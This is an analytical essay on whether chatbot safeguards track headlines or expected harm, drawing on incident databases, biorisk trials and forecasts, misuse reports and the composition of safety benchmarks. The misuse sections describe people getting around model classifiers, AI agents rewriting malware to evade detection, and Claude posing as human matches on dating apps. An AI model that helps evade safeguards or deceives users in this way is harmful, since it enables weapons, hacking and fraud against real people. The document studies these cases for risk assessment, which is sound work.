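Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest AI incident databases. Its founders were inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators examine crashes and publish their findings. The AI database instead relies on volunteers to submit articles and editors to review them. The incidents had 4,743 reports in total, with up to 58 for a single incident. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects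 the database's statistics.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in such a database:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that AI played a part.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
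4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Grok's replies of July 2025 passed the early filters within hours, but ChatGPT's private answer about measles did not pass the fourth filter until journalists investigated.

Differences at each filter compound, because a harm has to pass all six. As an invented example, suppose offensive replies have a 90% chance of passing each filter and dangerous technical answers have a 50% chance. About 53% of the offensive replies would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the dangerous answers would. If both happened equally often, the database would contain about 34 offensive replies for every dangerous answer.

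Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into three groups by how likely they are to be reported. The most likely are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement, which closely matches the Grok episode. The middle group includes terrorism-related incidents, which they say are suppressed for national security reasons. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes for years without anyone noticing the pattern. The grouping is their judgement, and they did not measure the likelihoods.

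In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two databases. They noted that both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear. Where a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision had been wrong. Their counts therefore depend on the coders' assumptions as well as on what journalists chose to cover.

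This bias is the best support so far for the complaint, although it supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. The filters suggest that any one embarrassing output is more likely to be covered than any one dangerous answer, which is the comparison that matters to a developer worried about its next bad headline. The news counts don't show that embarrassing outputs get more coverage in total.

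Press coverage doesn't guarantee a public response from the company. The AI Incident Database began recording formal responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of incidents added since then have one. Richards and colleagues also found that incidents with an identifiable responsible company did not reliably lead to more accountability, and that many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. A company may change its safeguards without saying so.

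### Why rising counts can mislead

The number of incidents in a database can rise because journalists pay more attention, more people use AI, or AI does more harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT, assuming that people use other chatbots in much the same way and that those chatbots respond about as well. They estimated that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those that went badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By this estimate, the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third,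 while the database entries increased sixfold.

The estimate is rough. After allowing for errors in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had grown while the harm per conversation had fallen at only 59%. A company's own disclosures can also shape the record. In their example, one of the 12 entries for 2025 came from an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Another developer with the same problem would look safer if it published no such statistics.

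Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks was rising or falling, because attackers don't disclose their tools and failed attacks go unreported. The same obstacles apply to attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. If a database contains few weapons incidents, such attempts may be rare, they may fail, or nobody outside a company or a security agency may have heard about them.

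New reporting laws may do little to change this. California requires a few of the largest AI developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over their systems, and New York will do so from 2027, but neither state requires the reports to be made public. Public databases could therefore keep recording the incidents that made the news, even if regulators learn of the most serious ones.

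### Whether one worry crowds out another

The complaint rests on the assumption that attention is limited, so a story about one kind of harm takes attention away from another. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a version of this assumption in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe did not make participants less concerned about the harms AI is already causing.

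Those results are evidence against the common criticism that catastrophe stories distract the public from present harms. The complaint about safeguards depends on the opposite effect, that stories about offensive chatbots make people worry less about weapons. That effect also seems less likely if readers can hold both worries at once, but the Zurich result does not test it directly.

The experiments also measured concern, which can grow without anyone giving something up. Airtime is limited, which is why the Olympics could push a foreign disaster off the evening news in Eisensee and Strömberg's study. An online newspaper has more room. A single article can also cover several risks, which is why the shares in the 27-country count add up to 115%. Engineers' time is limited too, so a developer could have to choose between two safeguards even if the public were equally worried about both dangers.

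### Coverage in 2026

Both news counts end in October 2024, seven months before Anthropic introduced its special safeguards against CBRN weapons and nine months before Grok's antisemitic replies. The counts therefore cover a period when developers had said less about uplift.

In 2026, major newspapers ran stories about AI, weapons and hacking, including New York Times and Wall Street Journal investigations of chatbots' answers about weapons. By then it was no longer true that the press ignored uplift, meaning the help AI gives people trying to cause harm. It is unclear from a few prominent stories whether the balance of coverage changed, because offensive outputs and abuse images also stayed in the news.

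A rising total in an incident database wouldn't settle the question either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news, and its monthly count has been rising. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this rise combines media attention, wider use of AI and any change in how harmful the systems are. The monitor also groups articles in four-day windows, so an investigation that newspapers cover for weeks can appear as several incidents.

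A better test would repeat Allaham and colleagues' search for 2025 and 2026 and publish separate figures for weapons and cyberattacks, for offensive text, and for political bias. It would also need to separate coverage of chatbots from coverage of military AI and record whether each article blamed a named developer. Monthly figures would help more than yearly ones, because a brief burst of stories could look like a lasting change in a comparison of two years.

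## How much harm each class does or could do: trials, forecasts and victim counts

The complaint's second claim is that uplift carries more expected harm than embarrassing outputs do. Testing it means comparing a small chance of a disaster with injuries that happen every week. Researchers have no AI-assisted epidemic to study, so the evidence on biological weapons comes from trials and forecasts. There are millions of sexualised images and conversations about suicide, but few people have measured how much harm each one does.

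### From paper to the laboratory

Trials of biological uplift usually compare people who have a chatbot and the internet with people who have only the internet. On written tasks, chatbots have become more useful as models have improved. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, asked 45 people with varying expertise to plan a biological attack on paper. The groups with a chatbot did not score significantly higher, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar trial with newer models, in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

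The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that non-experts with a chatbot had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the change in the success rate depends on how many people could already do the task. For example, 4.7 times the odds would raise a success rate of 5% to about 20%, and a rate of 50% to about 82%.

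*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similarly large effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

Making a virus takes much more than a written protocol. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

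For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used a chatbot.

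Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with chatbots completed that task about six days sooner. For DNA assembly, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

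The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

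This result could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate exercises, so even those who finished had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus on their own. But the models are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them and couldn't work on the problem outside the sessions. In an earlier eight-person pilot with more basic procedures, Anthropic found no uplift because everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people think. The larger trial supports that for growing cells but not for the rest of the process.

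### What forecasters think the risk is

To estimate how many deaths uplift in a laboratory could lead to, someone has to judge how many people want to cause an epidemic and what else stands in their way. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

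In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

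Experts in the same survey also judged safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%. It dropped to 0.4% if companies kept their best models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks, and if the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. That would undo nearly all of the increase, but the experts judged these measures together, so we can't tell from their estimates how much chatbot safeguards would achieve without DNA screening.

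A later survey gives a lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the laboratory trial's results and then estimate the risk of an outbreak. The median forecaster expected 27% of people with chatbots to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results.

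These answers are hard to reconcile with the 1.5%. By the time of the later survey, AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold, and the later definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. If the forecasters had believed the earlier conditional estimate, they should have answered with something closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. They were mostly different people, so nobody need have changed their mind, but I'd treat 1.5% as a high estimate of the current risk. (Both surveys asked about all human-caused outbreaks, and the later one explicitly counted laboratory accidents, which may involve no chatbot at all.)

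Individual forecasters also disagreed widely. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10% after they saw the results. Evidence of uplift would raise forecasters' median estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

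### Why sceptics doubt the danger

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 169 forecasters in a 2022 tournament considered human-made biological threats less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

One reason for doubt is that a lack of skill may not be what prevents biological attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University makes this point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, adding that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them. If a lack of motive prevents most attacks, a chatbot that supplies knowledge changes little.

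Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that most people with the motive for a biological attack lack doctoral-level expertise, and that a powerful chatbot gives it to them. This is a reasonable worry about models much stronger than those in the 2025 trial, but the historical record doesn't settle how many such people there are. Batalis thinks there have been too few biological attacks to tell whether lack of knowledge was the barrier.

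Attackers also have to release what they make. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin, a nerve agent, and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995, but its members leaked the liquid from punctured plastic bags instead of spraying it as planned. The attack killed 14 people, but a better release might have killed hundreds or thousands. Sceptics can read this as evidence that a recipe isn't enough. It also fits Jens Kuhn's point that chatbots could help with delivery, which trials of laboratory skill do not test.

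Anthropic's case for putting biology first depends mainly on severity. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, whereas most other weapons have local effects. Anthropic also argues that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the physical obstacles that used to protect people. The sceptics often agree, and conclude that governments should rebuild those obstacles. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the vast majority of things that would reduce the risk have nothing to do with AI.

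The large trial included only novices, but most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about trained people.

### Scientists using Claude

The best public evidence about trained users comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which details the five biology cases the company announced in September. Anthropic withheld the scientists' countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any scientist intended harm.

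In May 2026, Claude's biology classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain, in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system, and they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

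Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones. Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

The classifiers let the other three cases through. In about an hour, a customer of another reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. One scientist built a database of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. Anthropic says its classifiers let the toxin work through by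 design, because they are meant to stop novices from getting information about known weapons.

Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that states of concern run research with military potential and want to use American models for it, but says they do not show that an attack is imminent. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody had said they wanted to build a weapon, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

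The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. It also treats the cases as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI, which goes further than Anthropic's account of the biology cases. People working on a vaccine programme could have had several of the same chats.

Claude's help in these cases mostly saved time. A virologist can write a grant application without Claude, and the researcher who planned the bird flu experiments seems to have already had access to virus samples. Saving experts time could still matter if it let a state programme run many more projects, but the cases can't show whether that happened. They also can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples.

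### Hackers and their victims

Cyberattacks leave far more evidence. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker, apparently working in the interests of the Russian state, who used AI at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations. The hacker took over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. When security software detected the hacker's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it.

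Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, used Claude to speed up their thefts. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In about 34 hours, one suspect collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

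Unlike the biology cases, these attacks had real victims, but how much AI helped the attackers is still uncertain. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and criminals were selling stolen data long before chatbots existed. Anthropic assesses this uplift by how much AI increases the speed, breadth and depth of attacks. It argues that hackers with little skill can now run campaigns that needed a skilled team a year ago. That seems plausible for the cases it describes, but it is a judgement by investigators who saw only attacks that used Claude and so had no comparison group.

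Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. The number of bans is a poor measure of loss, because a more vigilant developer would ban more accounts. Counting stolen records is also a poor measure, since many stolen records never lead to fraud.

Other users worked on conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all.

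Almost all of this is serious crime or espionage on a familiar scale. It belongs to the catastrophic-uplift class only to the extent that the same help could one day shut down hospitals or a power grid. The evidence on hacking is therefore strong for moderate harm that is already happening and much weaker for the extreme harm the complaint is about.

### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks of all kinds. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm of different sizes, from negligible to catastrophic, by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or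 civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They put the chance for weapons and cyberattacks above 10% even with practical countermeasures.

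Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* presents the top five as urgent priorities. Two of them cover uplift and none covers toxic content or discrimination, which supports the complaint's ranking. False information is the only one that has much in common with an embarrassing output.

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The experts in the forecasting surveys gave 0.3% a year for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, or about 1.5% over five years. The 272 experts gave several times that figure for weapons and cyberattacks, although their threshold for deaths was ten times higher. Part of the difference is that a cyberattack could qualify by doing $100 billion of damage without killing anyone. Also, Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers, so a few very pessimistic experts could pull the result up, whereas the forecasting surveys reported medians.

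The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with countermeasures. That seems far too high for the milder risks, unless the experts were counting hard-to-define damage to society. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

### Counting victims now

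Harms to identifiable victims are already occurring in large numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate came from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted on X. It included pictures of people in swimwear and did not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones, so the number of victims must be lower than the number of images, though it could still be very large.

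Counts of child abuse material need similar care. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, received 485,000 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned material it had found in data collected for training AI, not images that a model had made. The count from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, is a better indicator because its analysts examine the material themselves. They found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

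OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure mostly reflects how many people use ChatGPT and how common suicidal thoughts are, so it isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Good answers may save some of these users. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million such conversations with chatbots went badly in 2025, which is closer to a measure of harm but doesn't show how many people went on to hurt themselves.

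Companies can also do harm on this scale with a chatbot that behaves as they intend. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that had built over 20 dating apps in which Claude posed as human matches. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude talked to at least 25,000 people on these apps and hardly ever broke character. Some of these people disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Nobody seems to have comparable figures for slurs and political bias. The evidence that hateful text leads to injury comes mostly from social media. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostility to refugees surged on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in places where people used Facebook heavily. Local internet and Facebook outages weakened this effect. Those posts came from people in a community encouraging one another over months, whereas a chatbot's slur is usually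 a single reply that the developer soon deletes. This difference is smaller for Grok, which posts in public threads where supporters can spread what it writes.

Political bias would do most of its harm by changing what people believe or how they vote. The UK AI Security Institute reports that more people are using AI to research political issues and that models are becoming more persuasive. A consistent slant in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could matter a great deal, even if no single answer injures anyone. Such a slant is harder to show in a screenshot than the occasional absurd answer that makes the news, and the two may need different safeguards.

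### An expected-harm comparison

For uplift, the simplest calculation uses the first forecast. AI that matches top virologists raised the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, and the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people:

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year

This uses the smallest epidemic that fits the definition, and some would be far larger. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 such epidemics, 900 kill 100,000 people each, 90 kill 1 million, nine kill 10 million and one kills 100 million. The average is then 370,000 deaths, and the single worst epidemic accounts for more than a quarter of the total. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that rare extreme events make up much of the total, so the average depends heavily on the cases that forecasters know least about. If one epidemic in 10,000 killed a billion people,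 that would add 100,000 deaths to the average.

The table varies the extra risk tenfold each way and shows the expected deaths per year for both assumptions about size.

| Extra yearly risk | If each epidemic kills 100,000 | If the average is 370,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 percentage points | 120 | 444 |
| 1.2 percentage points | 1,200 | 4,440 |
| 12 percentage points | 12,000 | 44,400 |

The top row fits the later survey best. After seeing the trial, the median forecaster put the total risk at 0.2%. That total includes accidents and attacks without AI, so chatbots could account for at most 0.2 percentage points. None of the median forecasts comes near the bottom row. That row might be reasonable for much more capable models, but anyone who uses it now needs an argument for why both panels were so far off.

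These figures are for AI as a whole. A single developer's safeguards prevent only the attacks by people who would not get the same help elsewhere. The operator of the covert platform, for example, switched to other models when Claude refused. If half of the would-be attackers could do the same, a developer's safeguards could avert at most half of the harm that its model would otherwise enable. In the scenario where safeguards brought the risk back down, companies also kept their best models closed, so attackers had no open-weight model of that quality to switch to.

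Suicide is the easiest of the other harms to compare, because it is also measured in deaths. If chatbots' bad answers caused the deaths of one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people that OpenAI counted in a week, 1,200 people would die, as many as in the middle row. A rate of one in 10,000 would match the top row. Nobody knows the rate, and any deaths that chatbots prevent would have to be subtracted. But chatbots' bad answers about suicide could plausibly cause as many expected deaths as biological uplift does at present, and some families already blame chatbots for a death.

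To compare deaths with other injuries, health economists often count years of healthy life. If each epidemic victim loses 40 years, 1,200 deaths amount to 48,000 lost years. If finding a fake sexual image of yourself online does as much damage as losing 5% of a year, or about 18 days, it would take 960,000 victims to equal the epidemic risk in the middle row and 96,000 to equal the top row. Grok produced about 3 million images in 11 days, so the number of victims may well have reached 96,000.

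If reading a slur completely ruined an hour of someone's life, which overstates the harm for most readers, 420 million people would have to read one to match the harm in the middle row, and 42 million to match the top row. A viral reply could reach that many people, but most of them would see it in a news story criticizing it. Unless hateful replies lead to violence or a political slant changes an election, the complaint is probably right that uplift carries more expected harm than headline-prone outputs in the narrow sense. The ranking is much less clear for abuse images and self-harm.

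The 5% and the one hour are invented, and some philosophers would reject the calculation whatever the numbers were. They argue that no number of small harms is as bad as a death, so ruined hours should never outweigh an epidemic. A concern for dignity can also give abuse images more weight, because making a sexual image of someone without consent wrongs them even if they never find out, and the calculation counts only the distress of those who do. Someone who takes both views would guard against epidemics and abuse images before slurs, even if the slurs reached far more people.

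## What safety training data and tests contain, and whether protection carries over between harms

The complaint's third claim is that developers' effort follows press coverage. Developers' budgets are mostly private, but developers and outside researchers publish many of the prompts they use to test chatbots. If everyone were focused on preventing embarrassing outputs, those test sets should contain many prompts about slurs and erotica and few about weapons. Some sets fit that pattern and others show the opposite, depending a lot on how their builders chose the prompts.

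### The make-up of four test sets

MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, hired suppliers to write prompts for its safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. According to *AILuminate* (2025), every hazard category gets 1,000 prompts in a confidential official set and another 1,000 in a practice set. Because the shares are equal by design, they don't show which hazards MLCommons considers worst.

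Reflection, an AI company that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in 2026, also divided its in-house test evenly among harm categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 15 categories with 100 conversations in each, all written by people. In about half of the conversations, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards.

Two other sets cover harms unevenly. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 prompts on national security and public safety. Specialists in breaking safeguards wrote them by hand. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse, uses 200 harmful prompts. It takes ten for each of 14 categories, mostly from an older benchmark, and the other 60 from a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots.

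The table merges similar categories and leaves out the MLCommons set, where every category has the same share.

| Harm | Knight and colleagues (500 prompts) | *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (200 prompts) | Reflection (1,500 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and explosives | 36.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Cyberattacks and abuse of code tools | 0% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Terrorism and other violence | 26.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
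| Fraud, privacy violations and other crime | 37.6% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Hate | 0% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Adult sexual content | 0% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Sexual exploitation of children and other child safety | 0% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Other sex crimes | 0% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Other, such as copyright and defamation | 0% | 21.5% | 13.3% |

Knight and colleagues left out hate and sexual content because their subject was national security. They left out hacking because they found it hard to set objective risk thresholds and to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. In Reflection's suite, the weapons and hacking categories make up 27% of the conversations, while hate and adult sexual content make up 13%. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, weapons and hacking make up 10%, and hate and adult sexual content make up 24.5%.

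The 60 prompts from real conversations account for the reversal. Of these, 44 concerned hate, adult sexual content or the sexual exploitation of children, and none concerned weapons. The researchers had capped the number of prompts in each category, so the full pool is probably even more lopsided. People who send chatbots harmful requests seem mostly to want offensive or sexual material. A developer that builds training data from its own users' requests would therefore collect many requests for erotica and very few about nerve agents, even if news coverage had no influence on its decisions.

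Knight and colleagues say that safety benchmarks often under-represent topics directly relevant to national security, although some examine social bias, hate speech or harm to children in depth. They give examples but did not count items across benchmarks. AIR-Bench, one of the broadest, has 314 risk categories, and of the 20 connected with American law, only a handful bear on national security or public safety. Some benchmarks on virology and weapons test what a model knows instead of whether it refuses. Knight and colleagues were introducing a benchmark to fill this gap, so they had a reason to stress its size. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) supports a milder version of the claim, describing coverage across safety tests as fragmented, with some categories repeated and others missed.

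Knight and colleagues suspect that developers may invest too little in safeguards against severe but unlikely risks, which fits the complaint that safeguards follow headlines rather than expected harm. They also note that answers about weapons are much harder to grade than biased answers, because a grader has to know whether the details are useful and how much they would help someone cause harm. The team therefore had experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for every prompt. The difficulty of grading could keep weapons out of benchmarks even without any press coverage of chatbots.

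### Why item counts are a poor measure of spending

Some test items take far more work than others. To check whether Beam would help a novice with a biological weapon, Reflection recruited 20 people without science backgrounds. Each had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Outside specialists wrote a 14-part marking scheme, and an expert graded every plan. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. This trial would add only 20 items to the biology total, a fifth of the number of copyright items in Reflection's suite.

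A developer can also run a large number of tests with little effort. Besides the 100 conversations in its main suite, Reflection tested Beam on about 1,065 biology questions and tasks, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had already written most of them. Nearly half of the items measure how much the model knows, and most of the others check whether it refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. Both kinds of test help Reflection decide whether a model is safe to release, but they don't prevent misuse.

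Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, to test whether Beam would give harmful help. Gray Swan ran 50 scenarios on biology, 50 on chemistry (including explosives and illegal drugs), 100 on hacking, and 50 on political persuasion and general misuse, a group that includes fraud, sexual content and discrimination. Four-fifths of these scenarios concerned weapons, drugs or hacking, compared with about a quarter of the conversations in Reflection's own suite.

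Training data is even harder to interpret. Reflection trained one copy of Beam for safety and another for ability, then merged them. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in the first stage of training the safety copy. In the next stage, which rewarded good answers, safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the mix. Both figures combine all harms. Before the second stage, Reflection also dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably. A training set may therefore contain few examples of a harm because the model learned to refuse those requests early.

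Builders of safety datasets and tests also have more reason to withhold weapons material than slurs. The specialists who wrote the marking scheme for the influenza trial left out several key steps so that nobody could use the scheme as a guide. Reflection's hacking tests came from a set that their supplier keeps private. Public data will therefore understate the work on weapons. It also leaves out developers' spending on classifiers, monitoring staff and account vetting, which may be much larger than their spending on test prompts.

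### Harms to children and gaps in the tests

Harms to children get a great deal of press, yet the usual safety tests seem poorly suited to them. This suggests that research effort does not closely follow headlines.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed a child or plausibly could have. The incidents involve recommendation feeds, robotaxis and school security systems as well as chatbots. The researchers classified each incident by type of harm and most direct cause. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third. Psychological harm accounted for 409, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

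In 59% of the incidents, the main cause was how people had deployed, designed or supervised the system, for example by offering an adult product to 13-year-olds. Deliberate or improper use caused 22%, and failures to protect data caused 4%. Only 15% came from faults in the model's own behaviour, such as unreliable or invented answers, which are the causes closest to what benchmarks measure. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model could pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm.

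Two of their cases show how. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app, so testing how it treated its users would not have protected them. In the other case, a 14-year-old boy talked with a Character.AI chatbot for months and then died by suicide. A test that grades replies one at a time can miss this kind of harm, because a relationship can become dangerous without any single reply breaking a rule. The longer conversations in Reflection's suite average three turns.

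The law also prevents developers from testing for child sexual abuse as thoroughly as they test for hate speech. Reflection says legal limits restricted its child-safety tests to text that testers may lawfully produce. The child-safety category in its main test suite excludes sexual abuse material, although a separate set of tests covered written themes such as grooming and sextortion.

Jiao and colleagues did not run benchmarks on the products in their incidents, so they inferred what tests miss from the causes they recorded. Their coders agreed only moderately about those causes, and the researchers call the findings on causes provisional. They also found the incidents mostly through news reports, so their collection has the same bias as other incident collections. The study therefore can't show that tests for harms to children are worse than tests for weapons. Its cases do show that a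 harm can be in the news for years while the standard tests measure something else.

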